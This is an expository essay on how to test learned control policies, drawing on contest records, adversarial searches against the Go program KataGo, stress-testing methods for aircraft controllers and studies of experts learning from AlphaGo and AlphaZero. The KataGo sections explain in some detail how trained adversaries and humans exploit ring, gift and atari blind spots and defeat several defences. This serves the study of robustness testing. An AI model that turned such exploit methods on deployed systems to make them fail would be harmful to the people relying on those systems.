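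The AI Clinician has moved slowly towards clinical use. According to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, researchers retrained it with penalties for breaking safety rules, and it became safer in the situations they considered. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, a registry entry, describes an earlier test in which off-duty doctors saw its advice on batches of patient data. It also announces a study with 64 participants in four intensive-care units, where the system would run in real time to prepare for a randomised trial. Imperial College London last updated the entry in February 2023, and the registry now lists the study's status as unknown. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a review, says that the link between survival and doses that match the policy's does not show that following the policy helps patients, and calls for randomised comparisons. These would avoid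 the main problem with the records, because chance would decide which patients got the policy's advice.

### How much an unbroken run supports

Games and races are easier to test live than medicine, and developers often announce the result as a score. Suppose a policy has the same probability p of winning each contest, and the contests are independent. The probability of n wins in a row is p<sup>n</sup>. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

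p = 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For five wins this gives 0.549, so a 5–0 score supports only the claim that the policy wins more than about 55% of the time. Ten straight wins raise that bound to 74%, 25 to 89%, 59 to 95%, and 299 to 99%. Showing that a controller fails no more than once in 100,000 uses would take about 300,000 consecutive successes, which is one reason live trials alone can't establish that a controller is safe.

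The best-known contests were these. The results are for the learned policy.

| Contest | Human opponents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 (Lockheed Martin's agent) | One F-16 pilot | 5 dogfights | 5–0 |
| Swift, published 2023 | Three champion drone pilots | 25 races | 15–10 |
| Abu Dhabi drone race, 2025 | Champion drone pilots | A knockout tournament | Won |
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | Two StarCraft II professionals | 10 games | 10–0 |
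| AlphaStar, January 2019 | One of the same professionals | 1 game | 0–1 |
| Gran Turismo Sophy, July 2021 | A team of four drivers | 3 team races | 70–86 on points |
| Gran Turismo Sophy, October 2021 | A team of four drivers | 3 team races | 104–52 on points |

### AlphaDogfight

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one dogfights. Heron Systems won the tournament, and its program also beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0. Lockheed Martin's team came second. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Lockheed Martin program also won 5–0 against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course.

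Lockheed Martin's program contained three policies, each trained for a different style of fighting, and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. Before the final, the team tested this version in 100 dogfights against only one of the three, a cautious shooter. It won 62, lost 26 and drew 12. The program then beat an expert pilot 5–0. The pilot may have been an easier opponent than the cautious shooter, but that score is weak evidence of how the program would do against other opponents.

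In the contest, the programs also received the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, and acted on this information 50 times a second. The pilot had to look for the other aircraft through a virtual-reality headset. In a real fighter aircraft, a program would have to use imperfect sensors to estimate much of this information, and Pope and colleagues list imperfect information among the things they still had to add.

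Then there were the rules. An aircraft did damage whenever it pointed its nose within a narrow cone at an opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − d)/2,500

The damage rate is 0.5 at 1,750 feet and rises to 1 at 500 feet. Shots from the front counted as much as shots from behind, and the Lockheed Martin program took many head-on shots. Air Force training rules restrict such attacks because the aircraft may collide. The team gave one of its three policies a penalty for flying too close, but the penalty applied mainly when the program was behind its opponent. A pilot who kept to safe training habits was therefore competing under slightly different rules from the program.

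### Drone racing

Swift, from the University of Zurich and Intel, raced real drones on an indoor track against three champions, beating Alex Vanover 5–4, Thomas Bitmatta 4–3 and Marvin Schaepper 6–3. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, but it would have won at least that many about 21% of the time if it and the pilots had been evenly matched. The 95% lower bound on its chance of winning a race is only about 42%. The race times are more informative. Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one, so it was probably the faster flyer when nothing went wrong. However, four of its ten defeats followed a collision with the opponent, and another four followed a collision with a gate.

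Swift and the expert pilots each had advantages in the comparison. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, against about 220 for expert pilots, and had an onboard motion sensor that measured the drone's acceleration. The pilots had only video, but theirs refreshed 120 times a second, compared with 30 for Swift's. They also had a week to practise on the track. Swift had trained for that track in a simulator corrected with data from real flights. Its developers warned that it might fail if the lighting changed.

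The Abu Dhabi races addressed part of that criticism. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat 13 other autonomous drones and then won a knockout tournament against human pilots, including three former champions of the Drone Champions League. The organisers designed the track and supplied the drones, each with a single forward-facing camera, so the Delft team could not choose conditions that suited its policy. A knockout tournament is a good way to find a winner, but it involves few races and eliminates a competitor after one defeat, so it is a poor way to measure a success rate.

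### StarCraft and Gran Turismo

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players command armies in real time and can see only the parts of the map near their own forces. In December 2018 it beat the professionals Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 each. Players objected that it could see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. It averaged fewer actions per minute than a professional, but in battles it could briefly exceed 1,000, all of them accurate. Wünsch was also playing a faction he didn't specialise in. When DeepMind made a new version use the camera, Komincz beat it in the only game they played.

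Each opponent faced a different version of AlphaStar in every game, so the two 5–0 scores were not repeated tests of one policy. The two players also could not spot a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next, as people normally can.

DeepMind then limited what the program could see and how often it could act, and entered it anonymously in the game's public rankings, where it placed above 99.8% of ranked players. This is better evidence than the 10–0 record because it comes from many opponents under fairer conditions. But it supports a weaker claim, since the best professionals are in the remaining 0.2%.

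Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy raced in a driving game, where a driver may finish first by pushing a rival off the road. This is against the rules of the sport, but officials must use their judgement in applying many of those rules. Rewarding only speed and overtaking would have encouraged Sophy to ram other cars, so Sony's researchers added penalties for collisions. If the penalties were too harsh, the policy gave way too easily. Sophy lost the team event in July 2021 and won it in October after further training. It had an exact map of the track edges and precise data on nearby cars, and it reacted in less than 30 milliseconds, roughly eight times as fast as a top athlete.

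Whether such advantages matter depends on the comparison. Fast reactions are a good reason to prefer a machine for flying a real drone, but a poor reason to credit AlphaStar with better strategy, which many people thought its early wins showed. A controller that has exact data about its opponent in a simulator may lose that advantage as soon as it leaves the simulator.

### Why the formula is too generous

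The formula for an unbroken run assumes that the contests are independent and drawn from the conditions the claim is about. Suppose a policy always beats half of all pilots and always loses to the other half. It would win every contest against a pilot from the first half, whether they flew 5 or 500, but its success rate against pilots in general would still be 50%. For a claim about pilots in general, all the wins against that one pilot count as a single trial, and the formula with n = 1 supports only a success rate above 5%.

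Repeated contests under the same conditions can also be near copies of each other. A policy that always responds in the same way to the same situation may win five times from one starting position using essentially the same tactic. But tiny differences sometimes change the outcome. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks on different graphics processors gave outputs that differed by about a millionth, and that over a dogfight this could turn a win into a loss. They solved the problem by rounding the numbers, but a tester who ran the program on only one type of processor would not have found it.

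Human experts can also improve as they learn how a policy plays. Komincz did better when he played AlphaStar again, though this was a different and more restricted version. A success rate measured over five games against a surprised opponent may fall once opponents have had months to study recordings, and the later rate is the one that matters for a policy that will face determined opponents. A better test would use many experts, draw the starting conditions at random from those the policy will meet in use, let the experts practise against it, and fix the number of contests in advance. This test could still miss weaknesses, because most opponents play to win in the ways they already know. Strong Go programs had excellent records until somebody trained an opponent specifically to beat them.

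## Searching for situations in which the policy fails

A policy's average score depends on how often each situation arises as well as on how the policy handles it. If a situation s arises with probability P(s) and the policy then fails with probability F(s), its overall failure rate is

Σ P(s) × F(s)

summed over all situations. Suppose one kind of position arises in one game of Go in a thousand, and a program loses every time it does. These losses lower the program's win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which ordinary testing would hardly detect. But an opponent who can bring that position about at will can win almost every game. *Adversarial search* is a deliberate hunt for such situations, often by a second policy trained only to make the first one fail.

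### Training an opponent for KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that many professionals use to analyse their games. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search that tries out continuations. Programmers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked is stronger than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

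The adversary, like KataGo, was a neural network with a search. It began with random play and trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. To predict KataGo's replies, it ran KataGo's network on the positions it was considering. It could not read the numbers inside that network and could only make legal moves, so it had no more access than anyone gets by running a copy of a program.

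An adversary that loses every game learns little, so the team first trained it against an early version of KataGo that used no search. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more.

The first successful adversary took 20 GPU-days to train. It beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by tricking it into ending the game too early under the scoring rules that computers use. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. Training a second adversary against the corrected program took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the 15,881 they estimate for training KataGo. That estimate is a lower bound, so the true share is probably smaller.

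This adversary used 600 visits a move and also beat the uncorrected KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures could be off by ten percentage points or more, but more search clearly helps KataGo. It is impractical as a fix, though, because 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The team also had KataGo search five positions with a billion visits each, after it had lost from all of them with a million. It still chose a losing move in all five.

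The adversary is otherwise a poor player. A copy of it played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a novice's ranking.

### Why KataGo loses the ring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty removes the whole group from the board, so when two groups are trying to capture each other, it matters which runs out of liberties first.

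The adversary starts a small group inside an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could usually save its stones by breaking out or by capturing part of the encirclement, but it plays elsewhere until it loses the ring and therefore the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary set up the inner group from move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, its estimate typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. A tester who relied on that estimate would therefore get almost no warning.

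David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. A natural way for it to count liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the same liberties can be counted again, so a group with six might seem to have twelve. Wu noted that the misjudgement disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the rest of the fight stays the same. He also estimated that large rings arise in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training would rarely have penalised the faulty count. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

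### Winning without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. According to *Human games*, a page of the team's records, Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo-based program on a public server, without computer help. In further games Pelrine gave that program up to nine free stones at the start and still won, although a human professional with nine would beat practically any opponent.

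Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a separate Go program, at 100,000 visits. The trained adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, partly because it kept predicting KataGo's moves instead of Leela Zero's, but that is still far more than a player of novice strength should win. Other people have since beaten several more programs in the same way. A tester who finds a fault in one policy should therefore look for it in others trained by a similar method.

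### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary with only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo playing with 4,096 visits a move.

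*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest adversary. Each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 visits, this program was about as good as the best humans.

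New adversaries beat all three. The table lists their win rates. The figures for the retrained ring attack on the December 2023 network come from *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary.

| Defended program | New attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 visits |
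| Constructed positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring with a very small inner group | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | "Atari" attack, with a long ring | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The gift attack depends on a rule against repeating an earlier board position, rather than on a ring. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones as if it could then take one back, but the rule forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked lost survives. Wu found that the network's outputs for such positions did not change when he changed the rule. The same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games.

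If the way convolutional networks pass information had been the whole cause, as opposed to half of Wu's explanation, the vision transformer should have been safe. Yet it lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. This result is consistent with the other half of his explanation, that large rings are too rare in self-play. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu adds that ring fights vary enormously, depending on the size of the ring, the liberties on each side and the state of the group inside. Each adversary finds one or two varieties that work and stops exploring, so training against it leaves most of the others uncorrected.

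The defences did increase the amount of computing that attacks needed. The ring attack that won 42% of games against the program from the nine rounds needed 26% as much computing as that program had used in total, although the atari attack needed less than 5%. The researchers found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. The bottleneck was finding new attacks to train against, which took 18 times as much computing as the defence over the nine rounds.

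### Programs in 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. According to KataGo's training site, the first official release to support transformer networks came out in July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in late August. The new networks are stronger and more efficient than the old ones. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they are weak evidence of how the new networks would do against an opponent that plays in an entirely different way.

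No one seems to have published a test of the new networks against a freshly trained adversary. The vision transformer's defeat suggests that changing the network may not have solved the problem. But that program was much weaker than KataGo and wasn't trained on ring positions, so its 78% loss rate is a poor guide to how the current networks would do. A network that combined convolutional and transformer layers was more robust on a set of ring positions, though still vulnerable.

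### Should anyone call these programs superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program is not superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it consistently. In the comments, a critic objected that people were merely carrying out a strategy that a computer had found with a sizeable fraction of the computing power used to train KataGo. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that nobody says the computer won when the players win with what they learned. The researchers' 2024 summary calls the programs "supposedly superhuman", but the paper it summarises calls them "extremely superhuman".

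The critic is right that finding the weakness took a lot of computing. But anyone with enough skill can now learn it from published games, and a controller that stays in use after its weaknesses become known will face opponents who can learn them too. "Superhuman" fairly describes KataGo's results against people who play ordinary Go, but the word is misleading if it suggests that no human can reliably beat the program.

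A match in July 2026 raised the separate question of how far ahead KataGo is in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin began the deciding game with an estimated 99% chance of winning and had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, so the result does not suggest that he would win on equal terms. The report describes the last game as a quiet contest over territory, so it probably didn't involve the ring attack.

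### Searching when there is no opponent

Most machines have no opponent, but an aircraft's controller may still fail because of an unlucky combination of wind, sensor errors and other traffic. The tester needs to find the failures that are likely to happen. Finding just any fatal combination is not very informative, because any aircraft will crash in a violent enough storm.

*Adaptive stress testing*, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 to test a system that prevents aircraft collisions, turns the simulator's random events into the moves of a second policy. The controller under test stays fixed. At each step t, the second policy chooses a disturbance x<sub>t</sub>, such as a gust or a sensor error, and receives the reward

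log p(x<sub>t</sub>)

where p(x<sub>t</sub>) is the probability of that disturbance in normal operation. If the run ends without a failure, the second policy also receives a large penalty, which is smaller if the aircraft came close to failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the disturbances are independent, the highest total reward goes to the most likely sequence that causes a failure.

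Suppose, as an invented example, that a controller crashes in one extreme gust, which has a probability of one in a million. It also crashes after three moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 50. The rewards are

log(0.000001) = −13.8

3 × log(0.02) = −11.7

The second total is higher because three moderate gusts have a combined probability of 1 in 125,000, which makes them eight times as likely as the extreme one. The search would therefore favour the moderate gusts, which an engineer testing only extreme weather might never have tried. The engineer can then replay the sequence to see what went wrong. The ranking depends on how accurate the simulator's probabilities are, and a fault found in the simulator may not exist on the real machine.

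This kind of search can also keep returning versions of the same failure, much as the Go adversaries settled on one kind of ring. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that, without training an opponent, looks for situations in which a policy plays badly. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps a varied collection of results instead of only the best one. A varied collection is much more useful to an engineer who has to fix the faults than many versions of one failure.

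### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures but does not give the total probability of failure. *Importance sampling* estimates that probability by making dangerous conditions common in the tests and then correcting for having done so. If p(x) is the normal probability of a set of conditions x, and q(x) is its probability in the tests, the estimate from N simulated runs is

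P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × Σ I(x<sub>i</sub>) × p(x<sub>i</sub>)/q(x<sub>i</sub>)

Here I(x<sub>i</sub>) is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the same kind of weight that researchers apply to patient records, except that the tester chooses q.

Suppose that a strong gust occurs on one flight in 1,000 and a sensor failure, independently, also on one in 1,000. The tester raises both probabilities to one half. A run with both then has the weight

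(0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) = 0.000004

If the controller fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, always when both conditions are present, the estimated probability of failure is

100 × 0.000004 / 1,000 = 0.0000004

or one in 2.5 million flights. Chance variation in the number of failures makes this uncertain by about 10%. Simulating ordinary flights would take about 280 million runs to reach the same precision.

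The estimate can still be badly wrong if the tester overlooks a cause of failure. Suppose the controller also fails whenever a certain kind of ice forms on the wing, which happens on one flight in 100,000, and the tester leaves that probability unchanged. The true failure rate is then about 26 times the estimate, but there is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 runs will include the ice. If one run includes the ice but neither the gust nor the sensor failure, it has a weight of about 4 and the estimate jumps to 0.004, nearly 400 times too high. Testers therefore often use adaptive stress testing or a similar search first, to find which conditions to make more common.

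### What a failed search shows

When a search finds no failures, the policy may be sound or the search may have been too weak. Several searches in the Go experiments failed against programs with serious faults. During the nine rounds of adversarial training, three versions of KataGo seemed fairly robust because the adversaries trained against them did poorly. The ninth adversary later beat all three. The atari attack won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and its progress had stalled after 1,401 GPU-days. A tester who had tried only that attack might have concluded that the program was safe at high visits, where the ninth adversary won 42% of its games.

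Stopping an adversary's training early can be just as misleading. The original ring adversary trained for 545 million steps, but it performed poorly against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million. A team that stopped three-quarters of the way through would probably have reported that search protected KataGo from the attack.

The bound for unbroken runs does not apply to a search that finds no failures, because the search does not draw its situations at random from normal use. Only a proof that covers every case can rule out failures. A useful report of such a search therefore gives its method, its access to the policy, its starting point, the amount of computing used, and whether results were still improving when it stopped. Several searches from different starting points are better evidence than one long search. Testers can also run the same search on a policy with a known fault, such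 as the 2022 version of KataGo. If the search misses that fault, finding none in the new policy is very weak evidence that the new policy has none.

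## Asking experts to judge unfamiliar decisions

The searches against KataGo produced games that it lost, so nobody needed an expert to recognise the failure. An expert watching a controller usually has to judge a decision before anyone knows its result, and at that point a decision better than what experts would do can look just like a mistake.

### Move 37 and move 78

Before AlphaGo began self-play, DeepMind trained a neural network on 30 million moves from expert games until it predicted the human move 57% of the time, according to Google's *AlphaGo*, published in January 2016. A second network learned to predict the winner from a position.

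In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally make this kind of move nearer the edge, because on the fifth line it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. Google later reported that, based on AlphaGo's data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it.

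The move puzzled the commentators and, at first, Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo and then advised its developers. After about ten seconds, he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. The Future of Life Institute reported that many commentators suspected some of AlphaGo's moves in that game were errors, and that these moves later turned out to give it an advantage. The commentators were also unsure who was winning, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, although Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned. Lee said that he had never felt he was leading.

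Google gives the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which professionals called "God's Touch". This time AlphaGo did make a mistake, which DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis identified as its reply at move 79. The program then estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate did not fall sharply until about move 87. Professionals correctly judged several of its next moves to be bad, and Lee won the game, his only win of the match.

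The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unusual a move is among human players. It was the same for two excellent moves, and would probably be as low for many terrible moves available in either position. The result of the game does not show whether a particular move was good either, since a player can win despite a bad move. In an interview published by the University of Toronto, an AlphaGo researcher said that it is generally hard to decide which moves in a game were decisive, and just as hard to tell which of AlphaGo's weaknesses led to its loss.

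### What an objection is worth

An expert's objection becomes less reliable as the policy improves, even if the expert's own judgement stays the same. Let m be the share of the policy's decisions that are mistakes, h the share of those mistakes that the expert objects to, and f the share of sound decisions that the expert objects to. The probability that an objection is correct is

mh / (mh + (1 − m)f)

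Suppose a Go teacher objects to 80% of mistakes and 5% of sound moves. If a beginner's program makes a mistake on 20% of its moves, the formula gives 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04), so 80% of the teacher's objections are right. If a much stronger program makes a mistake on 0.5% of its moves, only about 7% of the objections are right. In practice, the second figure would probably be even lower, because the strong program's sound moves are stranger and its mistakes are harder to spot.

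If such an objection has a 7% chance of being right, a veto is worthwhile only if letting a mistake through would do more than about 12 times as much harm as blocking a sound decision. That is rarely true in a Go game but easily could be in an aircraft near the ground, so a pilot may be right to take the controls from a policy that usually flies better than the pilot does.

An expert's veto can also stop people from collecting the evidence that would test it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an eighth move that was increasingly popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, called the move poor, and it soon vanished from professional play. He may have been right, but there were no new professional games to test his judgment against.

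When experts cannot fault a move, they sometimes look for an explanation other than the machine's skill. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that IBM's Deep Blue so surprised the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 that he accused the programming team of cheating. He maintained the accusation for nearly 20 years.

### Playing out the consequences

Go players can test a disputed move because they can return to the position and try something else. With a strong program, they look for the best replies to both the disputed move and the conventional one, then compare the positions ten or twenty moves later, when it may be obvious that one side's stones are in trouble. Fan Hui did something similar in his head when he connected move 37 with the stones around it.

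Judging a move by finished games alone would be slow. If one move wins 52% of games between equal players and the alternative wins 50%, someone would need about 4,800 games with each move to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. Players therefore rely on the program's estimate of who is winning, which may be wrong in the same positions where the program chooses bad moves. KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% while it was losing its rings. A second program with a different design, or a person trying to refute the move, provides more independent evidence.

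Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, writes that players around the world have used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, researchers replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The players' moves agreed with the program's more and more often over the centuries, and agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such a program became public.

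### Professional play after 2016

Agreement with a program could be mere copying, so it matters whether players also got better at choosing moves for themselves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each one, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after both. The quality score was

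100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move leads to a 55% chance of winning and the player's to 52%, the player scores 97.

Average quality changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that took it out of every sequence in the earlier records. After 2016 these novel moves tended to come earlier in the game, and their quality improved more than that of other moves:

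| Type of move | Improvement after superhuman AI (percentage points) | Compared with other moves before | Compared with other moves after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 1.11 | 0.61 lower | 0.09 lower |
| Other | 0.60 | – | – |

Leaving the known sequences had almost stopped hurting players, though on average it still gave them no advantage. The figures only weakly support the suggestion in the study's title that novelty caused the improvement. Each game has one novel move among as many as 60, so the extra half-point adds less than 0.01 points to the average move. New ideas may also have improved the moves that followed, but the calculation counts those as ordinary moves.

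The evidence against simple memorisation is better. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of those moves rose too. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also chose better replies after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line, where having memorised that line would not have helped. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that observing the AI's reasoning process seems to improve human decisions, which fits the way players study long continuations.

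A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the programs caused the change. The strongest evidence that they did comes from a natural experiment described in the review *Computers and chess masters*. Korean players serving in the army without access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also describes a study in which the improvement began after a free program came out in early 2017, reached two percentage points in less than two years, and was considerably larger for younger players.

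Much of the traditional knowledge about where to begin a game of Go seems to have survived comparison with the programs. Beheim examined 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024, mainly their first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Moves 3 to 5 followed the same pattern, and no new family of openings appeared. This is compatible with the results of Shin and colleagues, who scored the quality of 60 moves per game, because players can keep an old opening and play the later moves differently.

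KataGo was used to score players who had learned from it and similar programs, so any mistake the programs share would count as progress when players copied it. Go programs' evaluations have changed before. The AlphaGo version that beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0 in 2017 later lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* notes that the version that beat Fan Hui sometimes chose cautious extensions that modern programs rate as inefficient. KataGo's scores are probably reliable for ordinary openings, where its record is excellent, but they can't be used to check for its own blind spots.

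### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players had to work out the programs' ideas from games and suggested moves. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to extract such ideas from inside AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess entirely through self-play and, like KataGo, combines a neural network with search.

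A position produces a long list of numbers z in one layer of the network. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights v, mostly zeros, and v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. To find one, they take a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it considered and rejected. They then look for the v with the smallest total size that satisfies

v·z<sub>t</sub>(preferred) ≥ v·z<sub>t</sub>(rejected)

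at every step t. The inequality points the other way for concepts that the preferred plan avoids, such as the loss of a piece. The search for small weights removes whatever the comparison does not need.

Most of the candidate concepts were either familiar or useless outside one position, so the team filtered them. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and kept the concept only if the training helped in others. Training on a small set of examples sometimes helped as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training would have. The team also discarded the 27.1% of remaining concepts that they could reconstruct at least as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

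Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the surviving concepts without being told what they were. Each first solved puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
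| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked a pawn advance, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would lose. A strong player who sees the whole line can check this without relying on AlphaZero's evaluation.

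Schut and colleagues fairly call the experiment a proof of concept. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, a measure of how much chance could shift the average. That error looks too small. If each change is a whole number of puzzles, an average of 0.85 with two declines and three zeros implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still probably be more than luck, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

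The grandmaster experiment also had no control group. The weaker version of AlphaZero improved less when the team trained it on random positions, so the concept examples made a difference for that student. The grandmasters, however, may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already search for such moves. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), mentions players who considered AlphaZero's move and did not choose it. Those players had trouble evaluating the move, not thinking of it, so a habit of looking for strange moves might not have helped them much.

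### What learning a concept leaves unchecked

An expert who learns a concept and applies it to new positions shows that the policy's decisions follow a pattern that people can use. The expert can also object more precisely, for instance that the pawn advance would not weaken this particular king.

A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster agreed with AlphaZero, so solving it does not show that the idea is correct. A policy could teach a consistent misconception in the same way. If the concept were KataGo's counting error in rings, a student who learned it perfectly would score full marks and still lose the ring. A better test would have the grandmasters play on from the new positions against a strong independent program, using AlphaZero's move in half the games and their own first choice in the rest. Schut and colleagues suggest a related extension in which players try their own moves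 and see AlphaZero's replies.

The study also provides little evidence about decisions that nobody can teach, because its filters kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. It also looked only for concepts that a weighted sum can represent. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network, though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. That network's early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. An expert may therefore recognise the concepts involved in a decision but be unable to follow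 how the network combines them.

### Measuring pilots' trust

A grandmaster can spend half an hour on a puzzle, but a pilot whose aircraft is flying itself in a dogfight has seconds to decide whether to intervene. In practice, judging the policy means deciding when to look, when to leave it alone and when to take over.

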